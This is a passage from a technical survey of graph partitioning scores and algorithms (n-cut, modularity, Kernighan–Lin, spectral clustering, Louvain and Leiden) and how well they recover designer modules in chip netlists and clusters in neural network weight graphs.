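N-cut can't be used to choose the number of clusters, *k*, because merging two clusters never raises the score. The merged cluster's volume is the sum of the two original volumes, and the edge weight leaving it is at most the sum of the edge weights leaving the originals. A single cluster containing everything therefore always has the lowest score, so researchers set *k* themselves. Hod and colleagues used 16 clusters for smaller networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

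The two groups also define n-cut differently. Hod and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the sum and Filan and colleagues do not, so the natural division of the two triangles scores 1/7 with the factor and 2/7 without it. The discrepancy goes back to von Luxburg, who writes n-cut both ways on the same line, as if the two forms were equal. The random-walk result fits only the form without the ½, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Spectral Clustering with Graph Structure Learning* (2025) also uses that form. The factor doesn't change which division scores best, but anyone who compares n-cuts from different papers has to check for it.

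### Modularity and its random model

Modularity, the measure that Béna and Goodman used for their two halves, can compare divisions with different numbers of groups. Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced it to decide how far to divide a network. The share of edges inside groups is highest when all nodes are in one group, which is why they subtract the share expected at random:

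$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\frac{w_i}{m} - \left(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *wᵢ* is the edge weight inside group *i*, and *m* is the total edge weight of the graph. In the natural division, six of the seven edges are inside a triangle, a share of 0.857. Each triangle has half the volume, so the expected share is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and *Q* is 0.857 − 0.5 = 0.357. The bad division has only two edges inside its groups, so its *Q* is 2/7 − 1/2, or −0.214. Putting all the nodes in one group gives a *Q* of 0.

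The random model behind the expected share keeps each node's degree but cuts every edge in the middle and joins the loose ends at random. The average number of edges between nodes with degrees *dᵢ* and *dⱼ* is then *dᵢdⱼ*/2*m*. This is 4/14, or 0.29, for nodes 1 and 2, and 9/14, or 0.64, for nodes 3 and 4. An edge between two low-degree nodes therefore raises *Q* more than an edge between two high-degree nodes.

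If all *k* groups have the same volume, *Q* equals (*k* − 1 − n-cut)/*k*, so the two scores rank divisions with the same number of groups in the same order. They can disagree when the volumes differ, because the expected share is lowest when volumes are equal. If 90% of the volume in the chip with the multiplier and the controller is in the multiplier, and no wire connects the two, separating them gives a perfect n-cut of 0 but a *Q* of only 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. Cutting the multiplier into pieces will usually raise *Q*, because *Q* rises whenever the pieces have fewer connections between them than the random model expects.

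Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong group structure typically have values of *Q* between about 0.3 and 0.7. Such ranges are hard to apply across networks because the highest possible *Q* depends on the number of edges. Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007) calculate in *Resolution limit in community detection* that the maximum for a large connected graph with *m* edges is about 1 − 2/√*m*, or 0.8 with 100 edges and 0.98 with 10,000. The division that reaches it has about √*m* groups. They also warn that random graphs can have a high *Q*, so the value means little until it is compared with those of random graphs of the same size.

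### The resolution limit

Fortunato and Barthélemy also found that maximising *Q* can merge small groups that are plainly separate. Their example is a ring of 30 cliques, which are sets of nodes that all connect to each other. Each clique has five nodes and ten internal edges, and a single edge joins it to the next clique, so the graph has 330 edges. Treating each clique as its own group gives a *Q* of 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs gives 0.888.

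This happens because the random model expects only 22 × 22/660 = 0.73 edges between two neighbouring cliques, each of which has a volume of 22. The one edge that joins them exceeds this, so merging them raises the score. In a ring of only 20 cliques, the model expects 1.1 edges, and keeping the cliques separate scores higher. For five-node cliques, the higher-scoring division switches at 22 cliques. Whether merging two cliques raises the score therefore depends on how many other cliques are in the graph.

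More generally, two neighbouring groups that each have fewer than √(*m*/2) internal edges score higher when merged, even if only one edge joins them. A cluster with fewer than √(2*m*) internal edges may therefore be a combination of smaller ones. In a netlist graph with a million edges, that threshold is about 1,414 edges, far more than the ten-gate, four-bit counter has. Groups with more connections to each other can merge at much larger sizes, up to a quarter of all the edges in the graph. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) also points out that a few false edges are enough to merge two small, unrelated groups. A reverse engineer who misreads some wires in chip images could create such edges.

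Fortunato and Barthélemy tested five real networks, including an electronic circuit from a standard benchmark set, with 512 components and 819 connections. The division with the highest *Q* that they found had 11 clusters. They then maximised *Q* again inside each cluster, ignoring the rest of the circuit, which gave 70 smaller clusters. *Q* for the whole circuit was lower with 70 clusters, at 0.640, but each cluster still had more internal edges than expected under the random model. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, the same procedure turned 4 clusters into 15. Fortunato and Barthélemy did not compare the circuit's clusters with its designers' modules, so the test shows that the division with the highest *Q* can miss finer structure, but it does not show which level matches the design.

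The usual remedy is a resolution parameter, γ, which multiplies the expected share:

$$Q_\gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\frac{w_i}{m} - \gamma\left(\frac{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

With γ = 1 this is ordinary modularity, and a larger γ favours smaller groups. In the ring of 30 cliques, any γ above 1.36 makes the separate cliques score higher than the pairs. However, someone has to choose γ, and one value may not suit all the groups in a graph. For example, inserting a clique of 30 nodes into the same ring brings the total to 766 edges. The small cliques then score higher apart than in pairs only if γ is above 3.17, but the large clique scores higher as two halves at any γ above 1.81. No value of γ therefore gives the highest score to the division with each clique as its own group.

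Another remedy, the Constant Potts Model, drops the random model. It counts the edges inside each group and subtracts γ times the number of node pairs in the group, so γ acts as a minimum density. Any γ between 0.04 and 1 keeps all the cliques in the last example whole and separate. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) reports a proof that this score is "resolution-limit-free". This means that if a division is the best one for a graph, any selection of its groups is also the best division of the part of the graph they cover. The paper calls this definition weak because a method that returned the whole ring as one cluster would also satisfy it.

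A fixed density works badly for circuits because gates have few connections however large their module is. If every gate connects to four others in its module, 44% of the possible pairs in a ten-gate module have an edge, but only 0.4% in a 1,000-gate module. A γ low enough to keep the large module whole will also merge two ten-gate modules that share a single wire. *Detecting communities using asymptotical Surprise* (2015) proposes a score that starts to merge cliques only when the number of cliques is exponential in the square of the clique size. Modularity starts to merge them when there are roughly as many cliques as the square of the clique size.

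### Scores for graphs with layers

In a weight graph, edges run only between adjacent layers, but the random model behind *Q* allows an edge between any two neurons, so *Q* can be high just because the graph has layers. Suppose a network has four layers of 100 neurons, and an edge of weight 1 connects every neuron to every neuron in the next layer. Nothing distinguishes one neuron from another in the same layer. Yet grouping layers 1 and 2 together, and layers 3 and 4 together, keeps 20,000 of the 30,000 edges inside groups and gives a *Q* of 2/3 − 1/2 = 0.17. The random model includes edges between layers 1 and 4, so their absence from the real graph counts as good separation. N-cut has the same bias. It gives this division a score of 2/3, which is better than the score of 1 for splitting every layer down the middle.

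Using the direction of the edges does not remove the problem. *Community structure in directed networks* (Leicht and Newman, 2007) gives each node an in-degree and an out-degree, and sets the expected number of edges from node *j* to node *i* to *kᵢ*ⁱⁿ*kⱼ*ᵒᵘᵗ/*m*. An edge into a node with many outgoing edges but few incoming ones therefore counts for more, because it is less expected. For the four layers, directed *Q* is 2/3 − 4/9 = 0.22, higher than before. *Community detection for directed networks revisited using bimodularity* (2025) criticises directed *Q* for using direction only through these degrees. The direction of the edge between two particular nodes does not affect the score as long as the degrees stay the same.

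Speidel, Takaguchi and Masuda (2015), in *Community detection in directed acyclic graphs*, use a random model that respects the layers. It keeps each node's in-degree and out-degree, and allows edges only from one layer to a later one. If all edges in the graph run between adjacent layers, the model simplifies to

$$P_{ij} = \frac{k_i^{\text{out}}\,k_j^{\text{in}}}{\mu}$$

for a neuron *i* in one layer and a neuron *j* in the next, where μ is the number of edges between those two layers. For all other pairs, the expected number is zero. This amounts to a separate bipartite version of *Q* for each pair of adjacent layers, since each neuron can connect only to neurons on the other side. With this model, grouping the four uniform layers into two blocks scores exactly 0. A block of layers gets no credit for being a block, and only uneven connections within a pair of layers can raise the score.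 The star expansion of a netlist is also bipartite, with gates on one side and nets on the other, so a bipartite random model would fit it too. The layered model does not fit the gates themselves, because circuits with flip-flops usually contain loops.

In practice the choice may matter less than the uniform example suggests. Speidel and colleagues tested citation networks and other networks without loops, and found that maximising undirected, directed or layered *Q* led to divisions with similar layered scores. But a paper can cite any earlier paper, while a neuron in a perceptron connects only to the next layer, so the result may not hold for perceptrons. Filan and colleagues use n-cut without correcting for layers, but they compare the trained network with shuffled copies that have the same layers, so cuts between layers improve the scores of both.

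## Algorithms that search for a good division

A score can compare two divisions, but finding the best one is a separate problem. Alpert and Kahng report that dividing a netlist into two groups of equal size with as few cut nets as possible is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The difficulty comes from requiring balanced groups, since without that requirement a series of network-flow calculations finds the smallest cut fairly quickly. Minimising n-cut and maximising *Q* are NP-hard, meaning they are at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem.

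In practice researchers use heuristics, which return a good division without proving that it is the best. A poor score for a neural network may therefore mean only that the search missed a better division.

### Kernighan–Lin

In *An Efficient Heuristic Procedure for Partitioning Graphs* (1970), Kernighan and Lin wanted to place a circuit's components on printed circuit cards with limited room, using as few connections between cards as possible. Their algorithm starts from any division into two groups of equal size and swaps pairs of nodes between them.

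For each node *a*, let *Dₐ* be the weight of its edges to the other group minus the weight of its edges within its own group. Swapping *a* with a node *b* from the other group reduces the cut by

$$\text{gain}(a,b) = D_a + D_b - 2A_{ab}$$

where *A*ₐᵦ is the weight of the edge between *a* and *b*. The formula subtracts this weight twice because the edge counts as a saving in both *Dₐ* and *Dᵦ*, but still crosses the boundary after the swap.

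The bad division of the two-triangle graph puts nodes 1, 2 and 4 in one group and nodes 3, 5 and 6 in the other. Nodes 3 and 4 each have three edges, all crossing the boundary, so their *D* is 3. The other four nodes have one edge on each side, so their *D* is 0. Swapping nodes 3 and 4 gains 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 and reduces the cut from 5 to 1. No other swap gains more than 1.

The algorithm then locks nodes 3 and 4 and makes the best swap among the remaining nodes, even though every such swap now makes the cut worse. When it has locked every node, it returns to the best division it saw. In the example, the cut falls from 5 to 1 on the first swap, rises back to 5 on the second, and stays at 5 on the third, so the algorithm keeps the division it had after the first swap. This sequence is called a pass. A second pass finds nothing better, so the algorithm stops.

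The losing swaps let the algorithm get past some divisions that no single swap can improve. Suppose the left group contains two gates joined by an edge of weight 3, each with an edge of weight 2 to the right group, and the right group contains two gates connected in the same way to each other and to the left group. Swapping one gate from each pair cuts both weight-3 edges and has a gain of −2. Swapping the other two gates next has a gain of 10. An algorithm that accepted only swaps with a positive gain would never reach the second swap.

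A pass is slow on large graphs. In Zhou and colleagues' crossbar, which has 2,072 cells, the algorithm must choose the first swap from more than a million pairs. According to Alpert and Kahng, the time per pass grows as the cube of the number of nodes in a simple implementation, or roughly as the square if the program keeps a sorted list of gains. The result also depends on the starting division. NetworkX, a Python library for analysing graphs, starts from a random balanced division unless the user supplies one, so two runs can produce different results.

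### Fiduccia–Mattheyses

Fiduccia and Mattheyses, in *A Linear-Time Heuristic for Improving Network Partitions* (1982), made each pass much faster by moving one gate at a time. Their method also works directly on nets, so nets don't have to be converted to cliques or stars. A gate's gain is the number of its nets on which it is the only gate on its side, minus the number of its nets that lie entirely on its side. Moving the gate would make the first group of nets whole and cut the second.

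The b0 net in the four-bit counter joins four gates. If only the AND gate is separated from the others, moving it to their side means the net is no longer cut, so the net adds 1 to the AND gate's gain. If all four gates are on the same side, moving any one of them cuts the net, so the net subtracts 1 from each gate's gain. If they are split two and two, no single move changes whether the net is cut, so the net adds nothing to any gate's gain. A large net with many gates on both sides therefore doesn't help the algorithm decide which way to move them.

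A gate's gain is a whole number between −n and n, where n is the number of nets on the gate. Fiduccia and Mattheyses therefore sorted the gates into buckets, one for each possible gain, and took the next gate from the highest non-empty bucket. After each move, the program updates only the gains that have changed. Once a net has a locked gate on each side, it stays cut for the rest of the pass, so the program can ignore it. Fiduccia and Mattheyses proved that no net needs more than four rounds of updates per pass, so the time for a pass grows in proportion to the number of connections between gates and nets. On four chips with 214 to 306 cells, the program needed two to five passes and at most 2.1 seconds on a VAX, a computer of the period.

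The user chooses what fraction of the total area goes on each side, and the program allows a deviation as large as the biggest cell. The user can also fix some cells in place. That feature was meant for refining earlier divisions of a layout, but an analyst who has already identified part of an unknown chip could use it to keep that part together.

Ties in gain are a weakness of the algorithm. Alpert and Kahng report that on a circuit with 833 cells, 15 to 30 cells typically shared the highest gain at any moment. Choosing the cell that entered the bucket most recently gave considerably better results than choosing the oldest or a random one, possibly because cells that belong together then tend to move one after another. The original paper gives no reason for its own ordering.

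Simulated annealing is another way to escape a poor division. It makes random moves and accepts some that increase the cut, with a probability that falls as the run goes on. Alpert and Kahng cite a large comparison's conclusion that many Kernighan–Lin runs from random starts may be preferable to annealing for sparse graphs with local structure, and they think netlists fit this description.

### Multilevel partitioning

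Moving gates one by one works badly when a whole group is on the wrong side. Suppose a triangle of gates starts on the right, but its only outside connections are two edges to the left group, from two different gates. Moving any one gate cuts two edges of the triangle and removes at most one edge from the cut, so the gain is −1 or −2. Moving all three would remove two edges from the cut. A pass can sometimes move the whole group by accepting moves with negative gain, but this becomes less likely as the group grows.

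Multilevel partitioning merges closely connected gates before it divides them. Karypis and colleagues build a series of ever smaller hypergraphs, divide the smallest one in two, and then undo the merging one step at a time. At each step they transfer the division to the more detailed hypergraph and improve it by moving gates. If an early step has merged the triangle into one node, a single move with a gain of 2 puts it on the right side. The later steps can still separate gates that were wrongly merged.

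The multilevel approach became the standard for chip layout. Karypis and Kumar (1998), in *A Fast and High Quality Multilevel Scheme for Partitioning Irregular Graphs*, found that a version for ordinary graphs produced smaller cuts than spectral methods in much less time. Two years later, Caldwell, Kahng and Markov wrote that hMETIS had been substantially better than its rivals in both speed and quality since 1997. Kahng's 1998 list of research directions left out spectral partitioning, which had been on his earlier list. He also warned that researchers did not yet know what clustering should optimise, since the objectives were mostly ad hoc and no clustering heuristic directly optimised any of them.

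hMETIS is still a standard comparison. *ComPart* (2026) compares its results with those of hMETIS and KaHyPar, a later multilevel program, and gives all three the same total running time. It also uses a fast method for finding communities, of the kind described below, while it undoes the merging. Some newer programs run on many processor cores. *Deterministic Parallel High-Quality Hypergraph Partitioning* (2025) describes a program that runs on average 22.5 times as fast on 64 cores as on one core. It returns the same division every time, whereas parallel programs can otherwise give different results from run to run. The guarantee of repeatable output costs 15% more time and no quality compared with the program's default version.

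Random choices still affect the outcome. *A Multi-Level Framework for Multi-Objective Hypergraph Partitioning* uses the best division from ten hMETIS runs in its comparisons. The user must also choose the number of groups, which an analyst with an unfamiliar netlist does not know. The hMETIS manual describes the task as a division into "k roughly equal parts".

### Normalised spectral clustering

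Spectral clustering replaces the search over divisions with a problem that standard linear algebra can solve exactly. The simplest case is a division into two groups. Give each node *i* a number *fᵢ*, with Σ*dᵢfᵢ* = 0, where *dᵢ* is the node's degree, and calculate

$$R(f) = \frac{\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i f_i^2}$$

The ratio *R* is small when nodes joined by heavy edges have similar numbers. If each node's number is 1 divided by its group's volume, with a minus sign for one of the two groups, *R* equals the n-cut. In the natural division of the two triangles, nodes 1 to 3 get 1/7 and nodes 4 to 6 get −1/7. Only the edge joining the triangles contributes to the numerator, which is 4/49. The denominator is 14/49, so *R* is 2/7.

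Finding the best two-valued *f* is as hard as finding the best division. But if *f* can take any values, the smallest possible *R* is the second-smallest eigenvalue λ₂ of the normalised Laplacian, *L*ₙₒᵣₘ = *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*), and the best *f* is the matching eigenvector. Here *A* is the table of edge weights and *D* has the degrees on its diagonal. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor. For the two triangles, λ₂ is 0.205 and the eigenvector is proportional to

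(1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1, −1)

Splitting the nodes by sign recovers the two triangles. Nodes 3 and 4 have values closer to zero because each has an edge to the other triangle.

The method for *k* clusters uses more eigenvectors. Suppose a graph consists of *k* pieces with no edges between them. Then the eigenvalue 0 occurs *k* times, and the first *k* eigenvectors are constant on each piece. Using each node's values in these eigenvectors as its coordinates puts all the nodes of a piece at the same point. If a few light edges join the pieces, the nodes of each piece are still close together, and an ordinary clustering method can find the groups.

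Filan and colleagues apply this to a trained network as follows:

1. Build the weight graph and compute *L*ₙₒᵣₘ.
2. Find the eigenvectors for the 12 smallest eigenvalues, one for each cluster.
3. Treat the 12 values that each neuron has in these eigenvectors as its coordinates.
4. Group the points with k-means, which places 12 centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

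Filan and colleagues then calculate the n-cut of the resulting clusters. They leave neurons without edges out of the graph because computing the Laplacian requires dividing by each neuron's degree, which can't be zero. Finding the eigenvectors takes most of the computing time. Standard solvers do this by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, which is fast when the graph is sparse.

The result depends on where k-means puts its first centres, so researchers usually run it from several random starts and keep the tightest grouping. Filan and colleagues normally used the default of 10 starts, but clustering was less stable for large networks trained on ImageNet, so they used 100 for those.

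Nearly disconnected groups cause a more serious problem. Each group produces an eigenvalue close to zero, so its eigenvector is among the first 12, and k-means tends to put the group in its own cluster. This would explain the lopsided divisions that Filan and colleagues rejected.

### What the eigenvalues guarantee

λ₂ is never higher than the n-cut of any division into two groups, because allowing any values for *f* can only lower the minimum of *R*. By the same argument, the sum of the *k* smallest eigenvalues is never higher than the n-cut of any division into *k* groups. A researcher who gets a poor n-cut can therefore compare it with this sum. If the two are close, no algorithm could have found a much better division, but if the sum is far lower, a better division may or may not exist.

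The Cheeger inequality also limits how bad the best division can be. For a division into two groups, take the cut divided by the smaller of the two volumes, and let *h* be the lowest value of this ratio over all such divisions. Then

$$\frac{\lambda_2}{2} \le h \le \sqrt{2\lambda_2}$$

For the two triangles, *h* is 1/7, or 0.143, which is within the inequality's bounds of 0.102 and 0.640. The lowest n-cut for two groups is always between *h* and 2*h*, so a small λ₂ guarantees that a division with a fairly low n-cut exists.

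The proof also gives an algorithm for finding a good division. The algorithm sorts the nodes by their values in the second eigenvector, tries every place to split the sorted list, and keeps the split with the lowest ratio. That split always meets the upper limit. K-means clusters have no such guarantee, because k-means looks for tight groups of points and never calculates a cut. Filan and colleagues note that later work extended the inequality to more than two clusters. However, the upper limit in that work becomes looser as the number of clusters grows.

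The two sides of the inequality can differ greatly. In a ring of 100 nodes, λ₂ is about 0.002, while the best division, into two arcs of 50 nodes, has an n-cut of 0.04. An eigenvalue alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a graph divides, and researchers usually report the n-cut of an actual division.

### Newman's spectral method for modularity

Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006), used eigenvectors to maximise *Q* instead. The method starts from the modularity matrix, which holds, for each pair of nodes, the edge weight minus the weight that the random model expects:

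$$B_{ij} = A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{4m}\sum_{i,j} B_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

For a division into two groups, *sᵢ* is 1 if node *i* is in the first group and −1 if it is in the second. As with n-cut, the method lets the entries of *s* take any real values that keep its Euclidean length the same. The best *s* is then the eigenvector of *B* with the largest eigenvalue, and the signs of its entries give the division.

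For the two triangles, the largest eigenvalue is √3 and its eigenvector is proportional to (1, 1, 0.73, −0.73, −1, −1), so the signs again separate the triangles. The eigenvalue also gives an upper bound of 6√3/28, or 0.371, on the *Q* of any division into two groups. The natural division has a *Q* of 0.357.

To get more than two groups, the method splits each group again, using the degrees and total edge weight of the whole graph to calculate how much each split would add to the whole graph's *Q*. If the matrix for a group has no positive eigenvalue, no split can raise *Q*, and the method leaves that group alone. Both triangles meet this condition, so the method stops at two groups. The user does not choose the number of clusters. Fortunato and Barthélemy's procedure, by contrast, left out the rest of the graph when dividing a cluster.

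Repeated splitting can miss the best division. For example, if eight nodes are connected in a row, the leading eigenvector divides them into two groups of four, with a *Q* of 0.357, and any further split lowers the score. Dividing them into groups of three, two and three gives 0.378, but the method cannot reach this division because its first cut separates the middle two nodes. Newman recommended moving nodes between the two groups after each split, in the manner of Kernighan and Lin, which often improves the score but doesn't help here.

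Most entries of *B* are not zero even when the graph is sparse, so storing the matrix for a large netlist would take too much memory. The program avoids storing it by multiplying a vector by *A* and by the degrees separately. On a sparse graph, the total time then grows slightly faster than the square of the number of nodes. That is manageable for a perceptron with 1,818 neurons but slow for a netlist with millions of gates.

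### Louvain and Leiden

The Louvain method is much faster. Blondel, Guillaume, Lambiotte and Lefebvre described it in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (2008), and it takes its name from their university. It starts with every node in a cluster of its own and visits the nodes one at a time, usually in random order. It takes each node out of its cluster and calculates what *Q* would gain if the node joined the cluster *C* of one of its neighbours:

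$$\Delta Q = \frac{w_{i,C}}{m} - \frac{d_i\,\mathrm{vol}(C)}{2m^2}$$

where *wᵢ,C* is the weight of the node's edges to *C*. The node goes wherever the gain is highest, which may be back to its old cluster. If the method visits the two-triangle graph in order, node 1 joins node 2 for a gain of 0.102, since joining node 3 would gain only 0.082. Node 3 then joins them. Node 4 pairs with node 5, but node 5 leaves for node 6 a step later, and on the second round node 4 joins nodes 5 and 6.

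When no move raises *Q*, the method merges each cluster into a single node, adds up the edges between clusters, and starts again on the smaller graph. Here that graph has two nodes, and merging them would lower *Q* from 0.357 to 0, so the method stops. In practice the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of edges. Blondel and colleagues processed a graph of 118 million web pages in about two and a half hours.

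Louvain can return clusters whose parts have no connection to each other. Suppose two groups of nodes share a cluster and are connected only through node *v*. Later in the same round, other nodes move, and *v* follows them to a cluster where it now has more edges, leaving the two groups in one cluster with no edge between them. A typical remaining node has all its neighbours in that cluster, so moving it alone would not raise *Q*. The next stage then merges both groups into one node, which the method never splits. Splitting such a cluster into its pieces would always raise *Q*, because it cuts no edges and lowers the expected share.

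In *From Louvain to Leiden* (2019), Traag, Waltman and van Eck reported experiments in which up to 16% of Louvain's clusters were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. They proposed the Leiden algorithm to fix this. It adds a stage between moving nodes and merging clusters. Within each cluster, it starts again from single nodes and joins them into subgroups, but only where they are well connected. It then merges each subgroup, rather than each whole cluster, into one node of the smaller graph. If a cluster has fallen into two pieces, each piece becomes at least one separate node, and the next round can put them in different clusters. This guarantees that every cluster is connected. If users run Leiden repeatedly until nothing changes, it also guarantees that moving any part of a cluster to another cluster would not raise the score.

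Leiden is also usually faster, because after the first round it revisits only nodes whose neighbours have moved. Neither method requires the number of clusters to be set in advance, although the resolution parameter γ influences it. Leiden does not remove modularity's tendency to merge small groups, because that tendency comes from the score, not the search.

### Near-equal divisions

Even a perfect search may not give a single answer. In the ring of 30 cliques, merging neighbours in pairs raises *Q*, and there are two ways to pair them, which have the same *Q* and no pair in common. Another 225 divisions, each with 14 pairs and two single cliques, have a *Q* only 0.001 lower. Small differences in the order in which an algorithm visits the nodes can decide which of these divisions it returns, although the graph gives no reason to prefer any of them.

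Keeping only the best of ten runs gives a better score but hides this problem, so comparing the runs is more informative. Here every run would keep the nodes of each clique together, but the pairing of cliques would vary, so only the cliques would count as a finding.

| Method | Input | Cost | Must the user choose the number of clusters? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernighan–Lin | Ordinary graph and a starting division | Roughly the square of the number of nodes per pass | Yes, two groups of equal size | Result depends on the start; too slow for large graphs |
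| Fiduccia–Mattheyses | Hypergraph, starting division and balance limit | Proportional to the number of connections per pass | Yes, two in the original version | Many tied moves; large nets give no guidance |
| Multilevel (hMETIS) | Hypergraph and balance limit | Nearly proportional to the size of the netlist | Yes | Forces groups to have similar sizes; result varies between runs |
| Normalised spectral clustering | Ordinary graph without negative weights | A few eigenvectors, then k-means | Yes | Tiny, nearly disconnected groups use up clusters; k-means depends on random starts |
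| Newman's spectral method | Ordinary graph without negative weights | Slightly more than the square of the number of nodes, if the graph is sparse | No | Repeated splitting misses some divisions; merges small groups |
| Louvain | Ordinary graph without negative weights | Roughly proportional to the number of edges | No, but γ affects it | Disconnected clusters; many near-equal results; merges small groups |
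| Leiden | Ordinary graph without negative weights | Similar to Louvain, usually faster | No, but γ affects it | Many near-equal results; merges small groups if it maximises *Q* |

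## How well partitioning recovers the modules of flattened chips

Researchers can check whether a partition of a flattened circuit has found real modules by comparing it with the circuit's source code. Several teams have done this, but with different circuits and different measures of success. Some of their scores would be just as high if the algorithm had grouped nothing.

### The assumption of dense modules

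Methods that look for whole modules usually assume that connections are denser inside a module than across its boundary. Karadağ and colleagues found this assumption in several studies. Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering*, point out that such methods are accurate only if dense wiring correlates with common function, which they call "yet to be proven".

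An adder fits the assumption because its carry chain connects all its bits, but other ordinary modules don't fit it. Suppose a circuit picks one of two 32-bit numbers, XORs it with a key and stores the result. The designer wrote the selector, the XOR unit and the register as three modules of 32 cells each. Bit 5 of the selector feeds bit 5 of the XOR unit, which feeds bit 5 of the register. No data wire joins two cells of the same module. The only signals that connect cells within a module are control signals, namely the selector's choice signal and the register's clock and enable signals.

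If the analyst drops these large nets, the circuit splits into 32 separate chains of three cells. Partitioning it into these chains gives an n-cut of 0, the lowest possible value, but every chain spans all three of the designer's modules. Keeping the large nets doesn't help recover the XOR unit, because it has no control signal. All of its edges lead to other modules, so it contributes 1 to the n-cut, the worst value a group can have.

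Real chips mix modules of both kinds, so how often the assumption holds is a matter for experiment.

### Clustering gates by their wiring

Couch, Reilly and colleagues (2016) applied the assumption most directly. They split a circuit into densely connected parts with a heuristic for n-cut and used no information about what any gate does, according to Azriel and colleagues. They tested the method on different designs and on versions of one design that they had synthesised in different ways. Meade, Shamsi and colleagues (2018), in *The Old Frontier of Reverse Engineering*, report that the clusters of different designs partly overlapped. Couch and colleagues suggested that either the designs contained similar pieces or the method had made errors, but they did not look closely enough to tell which.

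Cakir and Malik compute coordinates for the parts of a circuit from an eigenvalue decomposition of its adjacency matrix, much as spectral clustering does. Their first study (2018) matched the blocks of an unknown circuit to those of a reference design. Their second, *Revealing cluster hierarchy in gate-level ICs using block diagrams and cluster estimates* (2019), matched over 90% of gates to the right blocks in designs of various sizes, including the open-source processor OpenSPARC T1.

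That is the best result for this family of methods, but the task was easier than a blind search because the method uses a block diagram, so the analyst already knows which blocks the chip contains. Such diagrams are often public, so the setting is realistic for commercial chips but not for undocumented ones.

The share of gates assigned correctly can also hide failures in small blocks. In the earlier example of a chip with a 9,000-gate multiplier and a 1,000-gate controller, a method that assigned every gate to the multiplier would get 90% of the gates right but miss the controller. Azriel and colleagues warn that control circuits contain few of a chip's gates but probably carry more of the information an analyst wants.

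Werner, Lippmann and colleagues (2018) applied the Louvain method with weighted edges to cryptographic circuits. They weighted each edge by its signal type (clock, reset, enable, select or other), the distance between the cells in the layout, and its betweenness, the number of shortest paths that run through it. Betweenness tends to be high for the few wires that bridge two groups. They then inspected the graph by eye and compared the clusters with a reference block diagram.

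They also changed the resolution parameter γ from one case study to the next. An analyst who knows roughly what the answer should look like can choose a γ that produces it. The study therefore shows that clustering can help an expert, but it is weaker evidence of how well the algorithm would do alone on an unknown chip.

Weber, Baehr and colleagues (2022) applied several graph clustering algorithms to gate-level netlists. They also studied the metrics for judging the results, and these metrics matter as much as the algorithms.

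### Measuring agreement with the design

Suppose a circuit stores four 4-bit words in sixteen flip-flops, and an algorithm returns two groups of eight, each containing two whole words. If a word counts as found when all its bits are in the same group, the algorithm has found all four words, even though it has not separated the two words in either group. Meade and colleagues use a similar case to argue against counting words, and instead use normalised mutual information (NMI), a standard score in clustering research.

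NMI measures how much a flip-flop's group reveals about its true word, and the reverse. It runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the two divisions are identical). Let *U* be the true division, with *uᵢ* flip-flops in word *i*, and let *V* be the algorithm's division, with *vⱼ* flip-flops in group *j*. Let *nᵢⱼ* be the number of flip-flops in both, and *N* the total. Then

$$I(U,V)=\sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{N}\log\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{u_i v_j}, \qquad H(U)=\sum_i \frac{u_i}{N}\log\frac{N}{u_i}, \qquad \text{NMI}=\frac{2\,I(U,V)}{H(U)+H(V)}$$

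*I* is the information that the two divisions share. *H* is the entropy of a division, which grows with the number of groups and is highest when they are equal in size.

The entropy is 2 bits for the four words and 1 bit for the two groups. Knowing a flip-flop's group narrows its word from four candidates to two, so the words and groups share 1 bit of information. The NMI is therefore 2 × 1/(2 + 1), or 0.67, whereas counting the words found gives 4 of 4.

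NMI can also give a fairly high score to a partition that groups nothing. Putting all sixteen flip-flops in one group correctly scores 0, but leaving each in its own group scores 0.67, the same as merging the words in pairs. When each flip-flop has its own group, the group determines the word completely, so the mutual information is the full 2 bits, and the score falls below 1 only because the groups have an entropy of 4 bits. The score for grouping nothing is even higher in circuits with many small words.

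Another common measure, accuracy, is the share of cell pairs for which the partition and the design agree on whether the two cells belong together. *Word-Level Structure Identification In FPGA Designs Using Cell Proximity Information* (Nathamuni-Venkatesan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) reports both measures for thirteen circuits on reprogrammable chips. On a 3,607-cell circuit that computes the discrete cosine transform, a step in image compression, its method scored an accuracy of 0.99 and an NMI of 0.76.

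The method kept together only 6% of the pairs of cells that belonged together, and only 27% of the pairs it put together belonged together. The accuracy is high anyway because almost any two cells in a large circuit come from different words, so leaving every cell ungrouped would also score 0.99. Across the thirteen circuits, the method kept together between 5% and 51% of the pairs that belonged together.

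No single score is enough to judge a partition, because a partition can merge modules, split them or mix up their gates, and a score that drops sharply for one of these errors may drop only slightly for another. Reporting the two shares of pairs alongside the NMI helps, as does including the score for grouping nothing as a baseline.

People can also disagree about the true division. Meade and colleagues describe a large chip as design blocks that contain modules, which contain words, and a partition can match only one of these levels. If the four words in the example belong to two modules of two words each, the partition into pairs scores 0.67 against the words and 1 against the modules.

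Different source code can also synthesise to the same netlist. For example, one engineer may write a processor's instruction register as a single 32-bit word, and another as separate fields for the operation and its operands. Finally, the synthesis program may merge redundant signals from two words, so that one signal belongs to both, but the usual form of NMI requires each signal to belong to exactly one word.

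### Grouping signals by similar logic

Meade and colleagues distinguish their task from the layout problem that programs such as hMETIS solve. A reverse engineer wants the division the designer intended, even if it cuts many nets and its groups differ greatly in size.

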